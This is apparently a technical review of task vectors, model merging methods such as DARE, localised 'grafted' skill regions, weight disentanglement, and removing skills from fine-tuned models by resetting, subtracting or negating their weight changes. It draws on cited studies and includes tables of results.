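A unit in a network multiplies each input x_j by a weight and adds up the results, so fine-tuning changes its output by the sum of the terms Δw_j x_j, where Δw_j is the change to weight j. DARE removes most of these terms at random and enlarges the rest. This can work because the average of the new sum over all random draws is exactly the original sum.

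Yu and colleagues prove that this average is correct, but it is correct for any p below 1, so it can't explain why the method sometimes fails. Explaining the failures also requires the variance, which is p/(1 − p) times the sum of the terms (Δw_j x_j)². The multiplier is 9 when p = 0.9 and 99 when p = 0.99. Random errors should therefore stay small if a unit adds up many small changes, and become serious if the changes are large or very few survive.

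DARE removed 90% of the fine-tuning changes from most of the models Yu and colleagues tested with little loss of performance. A mathematics model with 70 billion weights still performed well after losing 99% of its changes, but the versions with 7 and 13 billion failed at that rate. The method worked when the changes were no larger than about 0.002 and tended to fail when they were much larger. Dropping even 30% or 40% of the changes without rescaling the rest gave noticeably worse results.

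In most of Yu and colleagues' comparisons, keeping a random selection of changes and rescaling them also beat keeping the largest changes, particularly at high drop rates. When they dropped the smallest 70% of changes in a 7-billion-weight model, it scored 46.7% on school mathematics problems, but when they also rescaled the remaining changes, the score fell to 0.4%. The largest changes presumably make up most of the total already, so multiplying them overshoots.

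*A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) argues that dropping fine-tuning changes at random is sufficient but not necessary for keeping performance. To a first approximation, altering the change that fine-tuning made to a weight affects the loss in proportion to that change multiplied by the weight's gradient. If the alterations are unrelated to this product, their effects on the loss tend to cancel out. A procedure could therefore preserve the skill even if it treats positive and negative changes differently, but not if it systematically shrinks helpful changes and enlarges harmful ones.

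### Many subsets can carry the same skill

If a task vector is split at random into ten non-overlapping parts, each part is a possible DARE draw at p = 0.9. In a model where DARE works at that rate, each part should therefore reproduce the skill after rescaling, even though they can't all be the place where the skill is stored.

Khan, R and P (2026), in *Altair-Nidhogg*, tested how much the choice of random mask matters. They used Laya, a model of 421 million weights that reads a text and picks one of several described options. They measured how the weights of four specialist versions differed from those of a plain fine-tuned version. The specialists had learned, for example, to ignore instructions planted in the text or to cope with long padding. The average of the four differences kept 52% of the specialists' gains. When a random mask dropped 90% of the entries and the rest were rescaled,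 it kept between 49% and 53% across three different masks.

This seems to contradict the finding of Panigrahi and colleagues that random grafts fail in RoBERTa-base even at 1% of the weights. Rescaling probably explains the difference. Without it, a random 1% of the weight changes has on average a hundredth of the effect of the full task vector. DARE would multiply those changes by 100, giving them values that training never produced. So random subsets can carry a skill, but they use altered weights and a much larger region than the 0.01% in a learned mask.

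A random tenth of the weights would be enough to transfer a skill to another model, but resetting those weights leaves, on average, nine-tenths of the fine-tuning's effect on each unit. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to remove the skill, though a more carefully chosen region might work better.

But DARE's draws are spread evenly over the whole network, so they can't rule out that a skill depends on particular layers. Khan and colleagues tested this by copying only some of a specialist's layers into the plain model. For the specialist in long inputs, copying the lower half of the layers kept 98% of the gain, while copying the upper half kept 19%. The two halves are therefore not interchangeable, although individual weights within the lower half may be.

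Another specialist had learned to choose correctly when option names were scrambled. Its lower half alone kept 78% of the gain and its upper half alone kept 72%, although the two halves share no weights. Resetting the specialist's lower half gives nearly the same result as copying its upper half into the plain model. Resetting the lower half would therefore leave most of the skill in place, even though that half is sufficient for most of the skill.

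Training experiments also suggest that no region is unique. Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, drew 20 random masks, each covering 1% of a small language model, and trained only the weights in each mask with reinforcement learning. Nearly all matched or beat full-model training on mathematics and sorting tasks. Any two masks had in common about 0.5% of the weights they covered between them. Performance held up down to about 0.05% of the weights and collapsed at about 0.01% or below. Like the *SliceFine* results, these show that many regions can learn a skill, but not that the regions contained it before training.

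The choice of weights still matters. In *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026) chose masks by Fisher information, the measure of sensitivity that Panigrahi and colleagues used for comparison. Training only the top 0.1% of weights in Qwen3-1.7B gave 85% of the improvement in mathematics from training all of them, and the top 5% gave 99%. Random masks of the same size did substantially worse at every size. This conflicts with Adewuyi and colleagues' results, perhaps partly because they raised the learning rate at least a hundredfold for their sparse masks. Zhang and colleagues also say that the useful subset need not be unique.

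### Combining skills in one model

Recovering a skill in the pretrained checkpoint that was fine-tuned to learn it is the easiest kind of transfer. Adding the skill to a model that already has others is harder.

He et al. call their method for this Localize-and-Stitch. They find a region for each fine-tuned model, copy the changes in all the regions into the shared pretrained model, and average the changes where regions overlap. The method has no scaling factor to tune. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, of single models that combine 12 language tasks in RoBERTa-base or eight image tasks in CLIP.

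| Method | 12 language tasks | 8 image tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separately fine-tuned models | 81.1 | 90.5 |
| Learned regions of 1% (64 examples per class) | 75.9 | 79.9 |
| Regions of 5% that moved furthest (no examples) | 73.4 | 74.0 |
| Sum of whole task vectors, default scaling (no examples) | 62.6 | 69.2 |

Small regions clearly help, and choosing them without data lowers the average score on the language tasks by only 2.5 points, but results on some tasks are very poor. On the question-sorting task TREC, the separate model scored 93.8%, the combined model with learned regions 78.2%, and the combined model with regions chosen without data 46.2%. On QNLI, where guessing gives about 50%, the version without data scored 55.8%.

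Yu and colleagues combined larger models by adding whole task vectors. WizardLM-13B follows instructions well but solved only 2.2% of a set of school mathematics problems. Adding the task vector of a mathematics model raised this to 66.3%, slightly more than the mathematics model's 64.2%. Instruction following barely changed, but the score on a coding test fell from 36.6% to 28.7%. DARE made little difference to the mathematics result. The scaling factor was either 0.5 or 1, and choosing between the two again requires test examples.

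Yu and colleagues thinned task vectors to try to reduce interference between skills. This helped in some of their combinations, but Khan and colleagues found no benefit. Adding their four specialists' changes at full size lowered general accuracy by 9.0 points, and thinning the changes with DARE first lowered it by about 9.5. The two losses would be expected to be similar, because DARE's rescaling preserves the average effect of each vector, including its effect on other skills. Training skills in separate regions doesn't guarantee that they will combine well either. When Wang and colleagues trained eight tasks on weights that did not overlap, adding the changes together still lowered accuracy about as much as usual.

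The alternative to all these methods is to train on the data for every skill together. Khan and colleagues did this twice, and the resulting models achieved 120% and 116% of the specialists' gains. The best merge that they had not tuned on test items achieved 64%, roughly half as much. These results come from one small model and synthetic data.

### A shared ancestor

All these operations combine weights position by position, which assumes that a position has the same role in both models. Fine-tuning makes small changes, so two models that started from the same checkpoint usually match well enough, though imperfectly. Khan and colleagues added specialists' changes to plain models trained on the same data with a different random seed. On average, the resulting models kept 77% of the gain and lost 1.7 points of general accuracy.

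The shared ancestor must also be the model that fine-tuning started from. WizardCoder-Python-13B was fine-tuned from Code Llama, which is Llama 2 trained further on 500 billion tokens (pieces of text), mostly related to code. When Yu and colleagues subtracted Llama 2 instead of Code Llama, many of the differences were above 0.01, whereas the changes from fine-tuning were usually within 0.0002. Using DARE to drop just 10% of the differences from Llama 2 reduced the model's score on a coding test from 63.4% to zero.

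Subtracting the wrong ancestor from a fine-tuned model does no harm if the whole difference is kept, because adding it back to that ancestor always gives the fine-tuned model. The mistake matters when someone selects only part of the difference, which now includes everything the model learned in the intermediate stage. Users of repackaged models with unreliable records face this risk in practice. Unusually large differences can warn them of the mistake without any data.

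Transfer is harder between models that were pretrained separately. Swapping two units in a layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, moves those weights to new positions without changing the network's behaviour. There is therefore no reason to expect a given position to serve the same purpose in both models, and adding a task vector from one to the other may do little except damage the model that receives it.

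Some methods first try to align the models using a little data. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) uses a few labelled examples to estimate which direction each weight of the target model should move to reduce the loss, then uses the signs of those directions to mask the imported task vector. On two image models, it matched or beat fine-tuning the target directly on the same examples, and its results varied less with the choice of examples. *Cross-Model Transfer of Task Vectors via Few-Shot Orthogonal Alignment* (2025) also uses a few examples, but to rotate the task vector into the target model's coordinates. Transferring the changes to selected matrices worked better than transferring the changes to all the weights. Both methods assume that the two models have matching architectures.

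### SkillPacks for unrelated language models

When the models' architectures also differ, their weights don't match up position by position, so a weight difference can't be copied directly from one to the other. In *Knowledge Fusion of Large Language Models via Modular SkillPacks*, Du, Li and colleagues (2026) instead transfer skills by training. The source model, for instance Qwen-2.5-72B, writes answers to a set of prompts. They fine-tune the target, for instance Llama-3.1-8B, on those answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers. They then subtract the target's original weights from its new ones and compress the difference, which they call a SkillPack.

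In the embedding and output layers, the compression keeps only the largest changes. In the attention and feed-forward layers, it replaces each matrix of changes with a simpler approximation and stores the result with fewer bits. A SkillPack is therefore mostly a compact description of changes to all the weights, and only a small part of it is a selected region.

Packs of about 10% of the original size kept nearly all the performance of the fully fine-tuned target. Packs of 5% lost the most on instruction following, where they kept 95% to 97% of that performance. Du and colleagues also built packs from four stronger models and used a router to choose the pack for each input. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's average on ten tests from 48.7 to 56.0, compared with 55.2 when one model was trained on the answers of all the source models.

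The user can detach a pack and get the original target model back exactly, since its weights never changed. Removal is therefore trivial, but only for skills stored separately from the start. SkillPacks also need much more data than a learned mask, and one experiment used between 20,000 and 60,000 training samples. The data can be synthetic, so the original training set isn't necessary, but a pack can contain only what the target learned from the source's answers.

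## How far the regions of different skills separate

Unlike SkillPacks, ordinary fine-tuning on several tasks puts all the changes into one set of weights, so removing one skill without harming the rest is possible only if the skills are separate in some way. Two skills may be separate because they use different weights, so that their masks select different positions, or because a change made for one leaves the model's behaviour on the other unchanged. Someone who edits a model needs the unchanged behaviour. Positions are easier to measure, but a difference in positions does not necessarily mean that behaviour will stay unchanged.

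### Overlap and its chance level

Panigrahi and colleagues measure how far two regions coincide as

overlap = |γ_i ∩ γ_j| / |γ_j|

This is the share of the weights in region j, which mask γ_j selects, that also belong to region i. The measure isn't symmetric. If region i has 5,000 weights, region j has 1,000 and they have 100 in common, region i covers 10% of region j, but region j covers 2% of region i.

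An overlap means little unless it is compared with the level expected by chance. If γ_i selects a random fraction d of the model's weights (its density), each weight in γ_j has probability d of also being in γ_i, so the expected overlap is d, whatever the size of γ_j. Two random masks that each select 30% of the weights should overlap by 30%, so an overlap of 20% would be a sign of separation. For regions of 0.01%, or 8,500 weights in RoBERTa-base, the chance level is 0.01%, which is less than one shared weight on average. An overlap of 5% between regions of this size would be 500 times the chance level.

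That baseline is somewhat too low, because learned regions lie mostly in the middle layers and in a few kinds of component. If two regions fell within the same tenth of the model, the chance level would be ten times higher, at 0.1%.

Whether an overlap between two regions looks small or large can depend on the baseline. Panigrahi and colleagues compared their learned regions with Fisher regions of the same size, dividing the number of weights the two regions shared by the number in at least one of them. For regions of 0.01%, the ratio was between 7.6% and 11.4% on four tasks, and they called the overlap minimal. Two random regions of that size would give a ratio of about 0.005%, so the real overlap was more than 1,500 times the overlap expected by chance. Yet the Fisher regions worked much worse as grafts, so two regions can share far more weights than chance predicts and still differ greatly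 in what they do.

### Eight skills in one model

To see whether skills learned together occupy different weights, Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned one RoBERTa-base model on eight text-classification datasets at once. The model did about as well on each task as models fine-tuned separately. They then searched this model for a mask for each task, using that task's loss.

The eight searches began with an empty mask rather than the weights that had changed most during fine-tuning, which would have given them all the same starting guess. When Panigrahi and colleagues used a shared guess, the regions overlapped more, and a larger guess increased the overlap further. The measured overlap therefore depends on both the skills and the search.

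Starting from empty masks, Panigrahi and colleagues found regions that were "almost disjoint". If these regions were about as small as the single-task ones, random regions would be almost disjoint too, so the low overlap is weak evidence that the skills are separate. The pattern of overlaps is more informative. Regions overlapped slightly more for SST-2 and CR, which both involve classifying the sentiment of a text, and for SNLI and MNLI, which both involve judging whether one statement follows from another. They also mention that regions learned from different training sets for the same task overlap a lot. The positions of the regions evidently depend partly on the task.

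They also tested what each region does. They grafted one task's region into the pretrained model, measured accuracy on every task, and calculated a relative gain:

relative gain = (P_γ − P_0) / (P_1 − P_0)

Here P_0 is the pretrained model's accuracy on a task, P_1 is the accuracy of the model fine-tuned on all eight tasks, and P_γ is the accuracy of the graft. If the three values are 50%, 90% and 80%, the relative gain is 30/40, or 75%. A gain of zero means the graft is no better at the task than the pretrained model.

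Each region helped with its own task and a few related ones. The regions for SST-2 and CR helped with each other's tasks, as did those for SNLI and MNLI. The region for MRPC helped with QQP, which is also a paraphrase dataset, but the region for QQP did not help with MRPC. The region for QNLI also helped with QQP, presumably because both datasets contain questions. A region seems to capture something about the form of the input as well as the skill its dataset is named after.

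Panigrahi and colleagues then combined the regions of several tasks and grafted the union. The unions kept around 70% of the gain on the chosen tasks and related ones, without similar gains on the others, even though the search had not required the regions to work together. Adjusting the combined mask for ten gradient steps raised this to about 80%. Eight tasks have 256 possible subsets, so storing eight regions and combining them as needed takes far fewer resources than training a model for each subset.

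This suggests that a company could remove one skill out of three indirectly, by grafting the regions of the other two into the pretrained model instead of resetting the region of the third. It would need examples of the skills it wants to keep but none of the skill it wants to remove. On these figures, it would lose 20% to 30% of the gain on the skills it keeps, and an unwanted skill that resembles one of them would partly survive. Panigrahi and colleagues did not try the direct method of resetting one region in the eight-task model and measuring the effect on the other seven skills.

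### Learning tasks one after another

Separate regions might also prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which a model trained on a new task gets much worse at an earlier one. Panigrahi and colleagues trained a model on QNLI, then on the news-topic task AG News, then on SST-2. In their grafting version, they first found each task's region in a separate fine-tuning run. Then, for each task in the sequence, they trained only the weights in its region that were not in any earlier task's region. The table gives accuracy in per cent after training on all three tasks.

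| Training | QNLI | AG News | SST-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A separate model for each task | 88.0 | 93.1 | 92.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning in sequence | 67.5 | 87.6 | 92.0 |
| Grafted regions in sequence | 86.5 | 90.8 | 92.5 |

Grafting preserved almost all of the accuracy on QNLI, but it didn't produce one model with three skills. To test a task, Panigrahi and colleagues used only the regions for that task and the tasks before it, and reset the weights changed later to their pretrained values. The changes for AG News and SST-2 couldn't have interfered with QNLI because they were absent when it was tested. The experiment does show that three skills fit into small sets of weights that don't overlap, at roughly 5,000 weights per task. As with TALL-masks, the user has to assemble a different model for each task. Panigrahi and colleagues call this the method's major disadvantage and leave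 open whether grafting can produce a single model that does well on all the tasks.

### Skills in separate weights still interfere

Wang and colleagues tested the single-model case with an overlap of exactly zero to find out why accuracy falls when several task vectors are added together. Changes to the same weight might overwrite each other and erase information about each task, or the information might remain but the tasks might interfere with each other when the model runs.

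The researchers used eight image tasks, such as recognising car models, traffic signs and handwritten digits. They divided the weights of the image model CLIP at random into eight sets of equal size, assigned one set to each task, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each task by changing only the weights in its set. They added up the eight task vectors. No two tasks changed the same weight, so they could not overwrite each other's changes. Normalised accuracy is the merged model's accuracy on each task divided by the accuracy of the copy fine-tuned on that task, averaged over the eight tasks.

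| Fine-tuning | Separate models | Merged model | Normalised accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All weights available to every task | 92.8 | 71.5 | 77.0 |
| Different weights for each task | 89.8 | 68.8 | 76.6 |

The merged model fell short of the separate models by as much as usual. Keeping the weights separate had not stopped the skills from interfering with each other, though anyone who kept the eight masks could still have recovered each model exactly.

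Two skills can interfere even when they change different weights, because the effect of each weight depends on the others. In a network with two weights in a row, the output for an input x is w_2 × w_1 × x. Let both weights start at 1. Fine-tuning on task A raises w_1 to 1.5, and fine-tuning on task B raises w_2 to 2. For an input of 1, the model for task A outputs 1.5 and the model for task B outputs 2. A merged model with both changes outputs 3, which is wrong for both tasks. Raising w_1 changes the input to w_2, and w_2 then doubles that change. This can happen across the dozens of layers in a large model.

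Interference can occur even within a single layer. If a unit computes w_1x_1 + w_2x_2, changing w_2 alters the result for every input where x_2 is not zero, including inputs from the task whose fine-tuning changed only w_1.

Wang and colleagues used large random sets of weights, each an eighth of the model, and small learned regions may interfere less. When He and colleagues merged models, combining regions of 1% of the weights gave better results than adding whole task vectors. But those regions also contained far fewer changes, so the improvement may have come from the smaller total change rather than the separation.

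### Weights that belong to several masks

In models fine-tuned in the ordinary way, the masks overlap. Wang and colleagues counted how many of their TALL-masks included each weight. They called a weight "selfish" if exactly one mask included it, "general" if at least two did, "universal" if all did and "catastrophic" if none did. A sizeable share of the weights were in only one mask, and others were in none.

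Removing the changes to the single-task weights and the "catastrophic" ones improved the merged model, even though the single-task weights seem to carry what is particular to each skill. For the smallest version of CLIP, average accuracy rose by about 4 points with 8 tasks, to 75.0%, and by about 5 points with 20, to 65.4%. A change that helps one task also applies to all the others, and the harm to them can outweigh the benefit. But with TIES, a merging method that first discards small changes and resolves conflicts over whether a weight should increase or decrease, it was usually best to remove only the changes to weights that no mask included.

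The labels are less reliable than they sound because they depend on how the tasks' changes add up. If eight tasks each raise a weight by 0.1, the other seven tasks' changes total 0.7 for any one task. At a threshold of λ = 0.4, a task's mask includes the weight only if the task's own change is at least 0.28, so no mask includes it, even though all eight tasks change it in the same way. If four tasks instead raise the weight by 0.1 and four lower it by 0.1, the other tasks' changes total only 0.1 in size for any one task, and every mask includes the weight. Including it has no effect, because the eight changes sum to zero.

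With eight tasks and any of the thresholds that Wang and colleagues tried, a weight that all the tasks moved in the same direction can't be in every mask. A "universal" weight, which is in every mask, may therefore be one that the tasks moved in different directions, and a "catastrophic" weight, which is in none, may be useful to all of them. Counting the masks that include each weight is good for deciding what to drop from a merged model, but it is a poor guide to which weights the skills share.

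### A definition based on outputs

If separate positions don't prevent interference, it makes sense to define separation by what the model does. Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi (2025), in *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning*, use a definition from earlier work called weight disentanglement. A model has this property for a set of tasks if, for any scaling factors α in the chosen range,

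f(x; θ_pre + α_1τ_1 + … + α_Tτ_T) = f(x; θ_pre + α_iτ_i) when x belongs to task i

and the output equals f(x; θ_pre) when x belongs to none of the tasks. Here f(x; θ) is the output of a model with weights θ for the input x. On traffic signs, for example, the merged model should behave exactly like the model fine-tuned only on traffic signs, and on unrelated pictures it should behave like the pretrained model. The definition says nothing about positions, so two tasks may change the same weights and still satisfy it.

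Real models achieve disentanglement only approximately. For two tasks, Iurada and colleagues measure how often the merged model's answers differ from those of each single-task model on that model's task, then add the two rates. Computing this disentanglement error requires example inputs but no correct answers, because it only compares the models' answers with each other.

A simplified version of the condition explains why separate weights weren't enough. When the changes are small, each one alters the output by roughly its size multiplied by the output's gradient with respect to that weight. Task j therefore leaves task i undisturbed if

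τ_j · ∇f(x; θ_pre) = 0 for every input x of task i

The dot multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the results. The total depends on how sensitive the output is to each weight on the inputs of task i, not on which weights changed during fine-tuning on task i. In the experiment with eight random sets, each task changed weights that the other tasks had not changed but still relied on.

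### Training skills to be disentangled

Iurada and colleagues turn this condition into a training method called TaLoS. It fine-tunes only the weights to which the pretrained model is least sensitive, as measured by Fisher information, and freezes 90% to 99% of the model. Choosing these weights takes examples of the task being learned. Requiring data from every other task as well would be impractical, so the method relies on the researchers' observation that weights that hardly matter for one task also hardly matter for the others. When they used data from one task to find the least sensitive 10% of the model's weights and set those to zero, accuracy on the other tasks stayed about the same.

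Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, instead add a penalty to ordinary fine-tuning. For each layer, with ΔW as the matrix of changes, the penalty is

‖ΔWᵀΔW − I‖²

The OrthoReg penalty is zero when the columns of ΔW are at right angles to one another and have length 1. Both groups tested their methods on the same eight image tasks that Wang and colleagues used. The table shows average accuracy in per cent for the smallest version of CLIP. The figures for separate models are approximate and come from dividing the merged accuracy by the normalised accuracy.

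| Fine-tuning | Separate models | Merged model | Normalised accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary (Iurada and colleagues) | 93 | 71.3 | 76.9 |
| TaLoS | 88 | 79.7 | 90.7 |
| Ordinary (Liu and colleagues) | 91 | 70.3 | 77.6 |
| Ordinary with OrthoReg | 78 | 73.4 | 93.9 |

Normalised accuracy, which measures the merged model's accuracy relative to that of the separate models, overstates OrthoReg's improvement. Normalised accuracy rose by 16 points while the merged model's own accuracy rose by only 3, mostly because the separate models became much less accurate. With a larger version of CLIP, normalised accuracy reached 100.1%, and Liu and colleagues describe a score at or above 100% as ideal disentanglement in practice. But the scores imply that the separate models' accuracy fell from about 94% to 88%, while the merged model's rose from 84.1% to 88.2%. TaLoS lowered the separate models'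 accuracy less and raised the merged model's more.

Iurada and colleagues also tested LoTA, which follows the idea of localisation by training the weights most specific to each task. TaLoS produced a more accurate merged model than LoTA on all three versions of CLIP and all three versions of the language model T5. On the smallest CLIP, LoTA scored 64.9%, which was lower than ordinary fine-tuning, although it beat ordinary fine-tuning on the two larger ones. TaLoS looks for weights that are safe to change whatever the task. These can be largely the same for all tasks, since TaLoS does not try to give each task different weights. Skills can therefore combine well even when they change similar weights, and putting them in entirely separate weights does not necessarily reduce interference.

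The more disentangled task vectors were also better for weakening a skill. Iurada and colleagues subtracted a scaled task vector from the pretrained model, allowing accuracy on a control task to fall by no more than 5% of its original value. In the smallest CLIP model, this reduced average accuracy on the unwanted task from 47.7% to 24.0% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 11.0% with TaLoS. The benefit was much smaller in T5-large, where accuracy fell from 51.7% to 41.5% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 37.2% with TaLoS. In the T5 models, fine-tuning on one task hardly affected the others, whatever the method, so results from image models may be a poor guide to interference in language models.

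It is less clear why OrthoReg works. Liu and colleagues argue that it makes the task vectors of different tasks nearly perpendicular, and they found that the angles did move closer to perpendicular. But in the experiment with eight random sets, every pair of task vectors was exactly perpendicular, because no weight had a nonzero change in both, and this did not improve the merged model. The proof behind OrthoReg assumes that the gradient on a task's inputs points in nearly the same direction as the task vector, which can't be true when the task could change only an eighth of the weights. Perpendicular task vectors are therefore not enough in general to improve a merged model, and some of OrthoReg's benefit may come from its effect on the size of the changes.

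Like the ℓ1 penalty, both methods must be applied during fine-tuning, so they cannot help with a model that someone else has already fine-tuned.

### Entanglement and the damage from unlearning

More entangled knowledge should be harder to unlearn without damaging other knowledge. Earlier studies tested this by changing the data or the unlearning method. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) instead changed the model and kept the data and unlearning method fixed.

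They trained six language models of 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, with biology as the knowledge to be forgotten. For a share of the training that differed between models, they steered what the models learned from biology articles into a small reserved set of weights. The share was zero for the first model, the last 20% for the second, and so on up to 100% for the sixth. They used this steering only to vary how entangled biology was with other subjects, and didn't delete the reserved weights afterwards.

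To check that the steering had worked, they compared the models' final-layer features for biology articles with those for unrelated articles. By all three measures, the two groups moved further apart as the steered share of training grew. Most of the change came as that share rose from 40% to 60%.

Wybitul and colleagues then applied three unlearning methods, all of which need retained data, to every model. The first raises the loss on biology while training on the retained text. The second trains on the retained text while pushing all the weights away from their starting values. The third scrambles the model's internal features for biology while holding its other features in place. To compare the models fairly, they measured the damage to unrelated subjects when the loss on biology had risen by 0.4.

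Under the first and third methods, the most disentangled models suffered about a quarter as much damage as the most entangled one. Under the second, the most entangled model suffered only about 1.3 times as much damage as they did, and the margins of error overlapped. Damage did not perfectly follow the order of entanglement under the third method either, since the model with 20% steered training did about as well as the most disentangled ones. That method did very little damage to any model, so its fourfold difference is between two small numbers.

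Subjects such as medicine and chemistry are a harder test, because they have more in common with biology and the unlearning methods didn't train on them as retained data. The first method again did about four times as much damage to the most entangled model. The second gave the expected order, though the margins of error overlapped, and the third gave no clear order.

Since the data and the unlearning methods were the same throughout, the differences must come from the models. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training procedure may have changed more than entanglement. It likely also changed where the knowledge is stored, because steering biology into reserved weights separates its features from those of other subjects and also concentrates the knowledge in a known place. The unlearning methods received no information about the reserved weights, but methods that follow gradients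 may have changed those weights most anyway. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model's internal organisation affects how cleanly it can forget, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from disentangled features and how much from separate weights.

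## Removing a skill by reversing or subtracting its weight changes

Resetting a region to its pretrained values removes a skill from the fine-tuned model only if the region is necessary for the skill, and a successful graft shows only that it is sufficient.

### A sufficient region need not be necessary

Suppose a model has only two weights, *a* and *b*. Fine-tuning moves them from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the model has skill 1 whenever *a* + *b* is at least 1. Grafting only *a* onto the original model gives (1, 0), which has the skill. Resetting only *a* in the fine-tuned model gives (0, 1), which also has it. So *a* is sufficient for skill 1 but not necessary, and the same is true of *b*.

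Resetting both weights removes the skill, which is fine if the model learned nothing else. Now suppose fine-tuning also taught skill 2, which requires b to be at least 1.

| Edit to the fine-tuned model | (a, b) | Skill 1 | Skill 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | (1, 1) | works | works |
| Reset a | (0, 1) | works | works |
| Reset b | (1, 0) | works | fails |
| Reset both | (0, 0) | fails | fails |
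| Set a to −1 | (−1, 1) | fails | works |

In this model, resetting weights to their pretrained values cannot both remove skill 1 and spare skill 2, whichever weights are chosen. Setting only a to −1 achieves both, but a did not have that value before or after fine-tuning. A mask specifies which weights to change, but not their new values.

There is a simple relation between resetting and grafting:

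θ_ft − γ ⊙ τ = θ_pre + (1 − γ) ⊙ τ

Resetting a region gives the same model as grafting everything outside it, so the region is necessary only if that graft fails. For the regions in RoBERTa-base, the graft would cover 99.99% of the weights. The earlier results on random subsets suggest that so many changes could often produce the skill without the region. However, a learned region contains unusually helpful changes, so losing it might matter more than losing a random one.

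To settle whether a skill depends on its learned region, one could reset that region in a fine-tuned model and compare the damage with that from resetting a random region of the same size. Panigrahi and colleagues report no such test. They did reset weights when they trained three tasks in sequence, but training had changed only the weights in the tasks' regions, so resetting the later changes was bound to undo the later training. The 2026 paper *Crafting Reversible SFT Behaviors in Large Language Models* also creates this dependence through training, by forcing a behaviour into a sparse set of components during fine-tuning.

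Related work on networks' internal signals has found the same gap. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) examines small transformers that look up which value belongs to a key. It predicts that deleting several parts together can cause a collapse, and that copying a signal into a site can suggest a different role for that site than deleting the signal there. Trained networks showed both effects. When deleting a set of parts already caused a clean collapse, enlarging the set even reversed the effect instead of deepening it, so an editor can't assume that a larger deletion is safer.

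A deletion that has no effect on performance is also hard to interpret. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) examines experiments in which researchers train a probe, a simple classifier, to read some quantity from a model's hidden features, then delete the direction the probe relied on and see whether the model gets worse at its task. In every case tested, a probe retrained after the deletion was as accurate as before, because the information was still present in other directions. When Jiang deleted the information more thoroughly, features that had looked irrelevant turned out to account for most of the model's performance on the task. The experiments concern hidden features, but the same caution applies to weights. If resetting a region has no effect, the region isn't necessary, but the model may still be using it, just as the model with two weights uses *a*.

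### Resetting, subtracting and negating

Three different operations go by the name of removing a skill's weight changes. They need different checkpoints and can produce quite different models.

Resetting a region leaves each weight at either its fine-tuned or its pretrained value, so it cannot produce the −1 in the example.

Subtracting one skill's task vector from a model with several skills gives

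θ_edit = θ_multi − ατ_i

Here θ_multi is the model with all the skills, and τ_i comes from an expert, a separate copy fine-tuned on skill i alone. The factor α sets the strength of the edit. The edited weights can take values they never had in training.

*Task Vector Bases* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) follows Ilharco and colleagues in defining task negation as θ_pre − λτ. Subtracting the scaled task vector λτ from the pretrained weights θ_pre moves the weights past the pretrained model, in the opposite direction from fine-tuning.

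If a model has learned only one skill, subtraction and negation move its weights along the same line. Subtracting the task vector once returns the model to θ_pre, and subtracting more of it goes past that point. This no longer holds with several skills, because a model trained on all of them together may not contain the changes that a separately trained expert made, in which case subtracting those changes doesn't undo anything the joint training did.

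In the example, suppose an expert in skill 1, trained from (0, 0), moved both weights equally and stopped at (0.5, 0.5). Subtracting its changes from (1, 1) gives (0.5, 0.5), which still has skill 1 but has lost skill 2, the opposite of the intended edit. Another expert might have moved only a, to (1, 0). Subtracting its changes once gives (0, 1) and removes neither skill. Subtracting them twice gives (−1, 1), which removes skill 1 and keeps skill 2. Both experts perform skill 1 equally well, so their performance doesn't indicate whose changes will work better for removing it.

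### Negating past the pretrained model

Ilharco and colleagues ran the first well-known tests of negation in 2022. They fine-tuned CLIP separately on eight image tasks and subtracted each scaled task vector from the pretrained model. Their control task was ImageNet, a large collection of everyday pictures. They compared negation with adding a random vector of the same size in each layer, and with gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on the target task. These are the average accuracies, in per cent, for the smallest and largest versions of CLIP they used:

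| Method | Smallest: target | Smallest: control | Largest: target | Largest: control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretrained model | 48.3 | 63.4 | 64.8 | 75.5 |
| Negation | 24.0 | 60.9 | 19.0 | 72.9 |
| Random vector | 45.7 | 61.5 | 60.9 | 72.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 2.7 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 16.3 |

The random vector hardly affected the target skills, so the direction of the task vector matters. But the random vector lowered control accuracy about as much as negation did, and exactly as much in the largest version, so the side effects of negation here were roughly those of any change of that size. Gradient ascent removed the target skills by severely damaging the model.

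Negation did not remove the skills completely either. The negated models scored 19% to 24%, while guessing would average about 5% across the eight tasks. The lost ability came from CLIP's pretraining, so removing it is a harder problem than undoing fine-tuning. The measurements cover only the models' answers, so they don't show whether the skills were erased or suppressed.

In the other test, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early text generator, on highly toxic online comments until 57% of its outputs were toxic. They then subtracted the scaled task vector from the original model, which reduced its toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8% of a thousand samples. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9 on Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning the original model on non-toxic comments instead left 1.8% of outputs toxic and raised perplexity to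 17.2. The toxic comments came from an existing dataset, Civil Comments, so the edit did not require the model's own training data.

### Subtracting only selected changes

A whole task vector includes many changes that may do nothing for the target skill and still harm others. Tian, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Task Vectors*, therefore apply a mask before subtracting. Their method, selective task arithmetic, gives each weight θ_i of the fine-tuned model an importance score:

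I_i = Σ_j |θ_i × ∂L(x_j, y_j)/∂θ_i|

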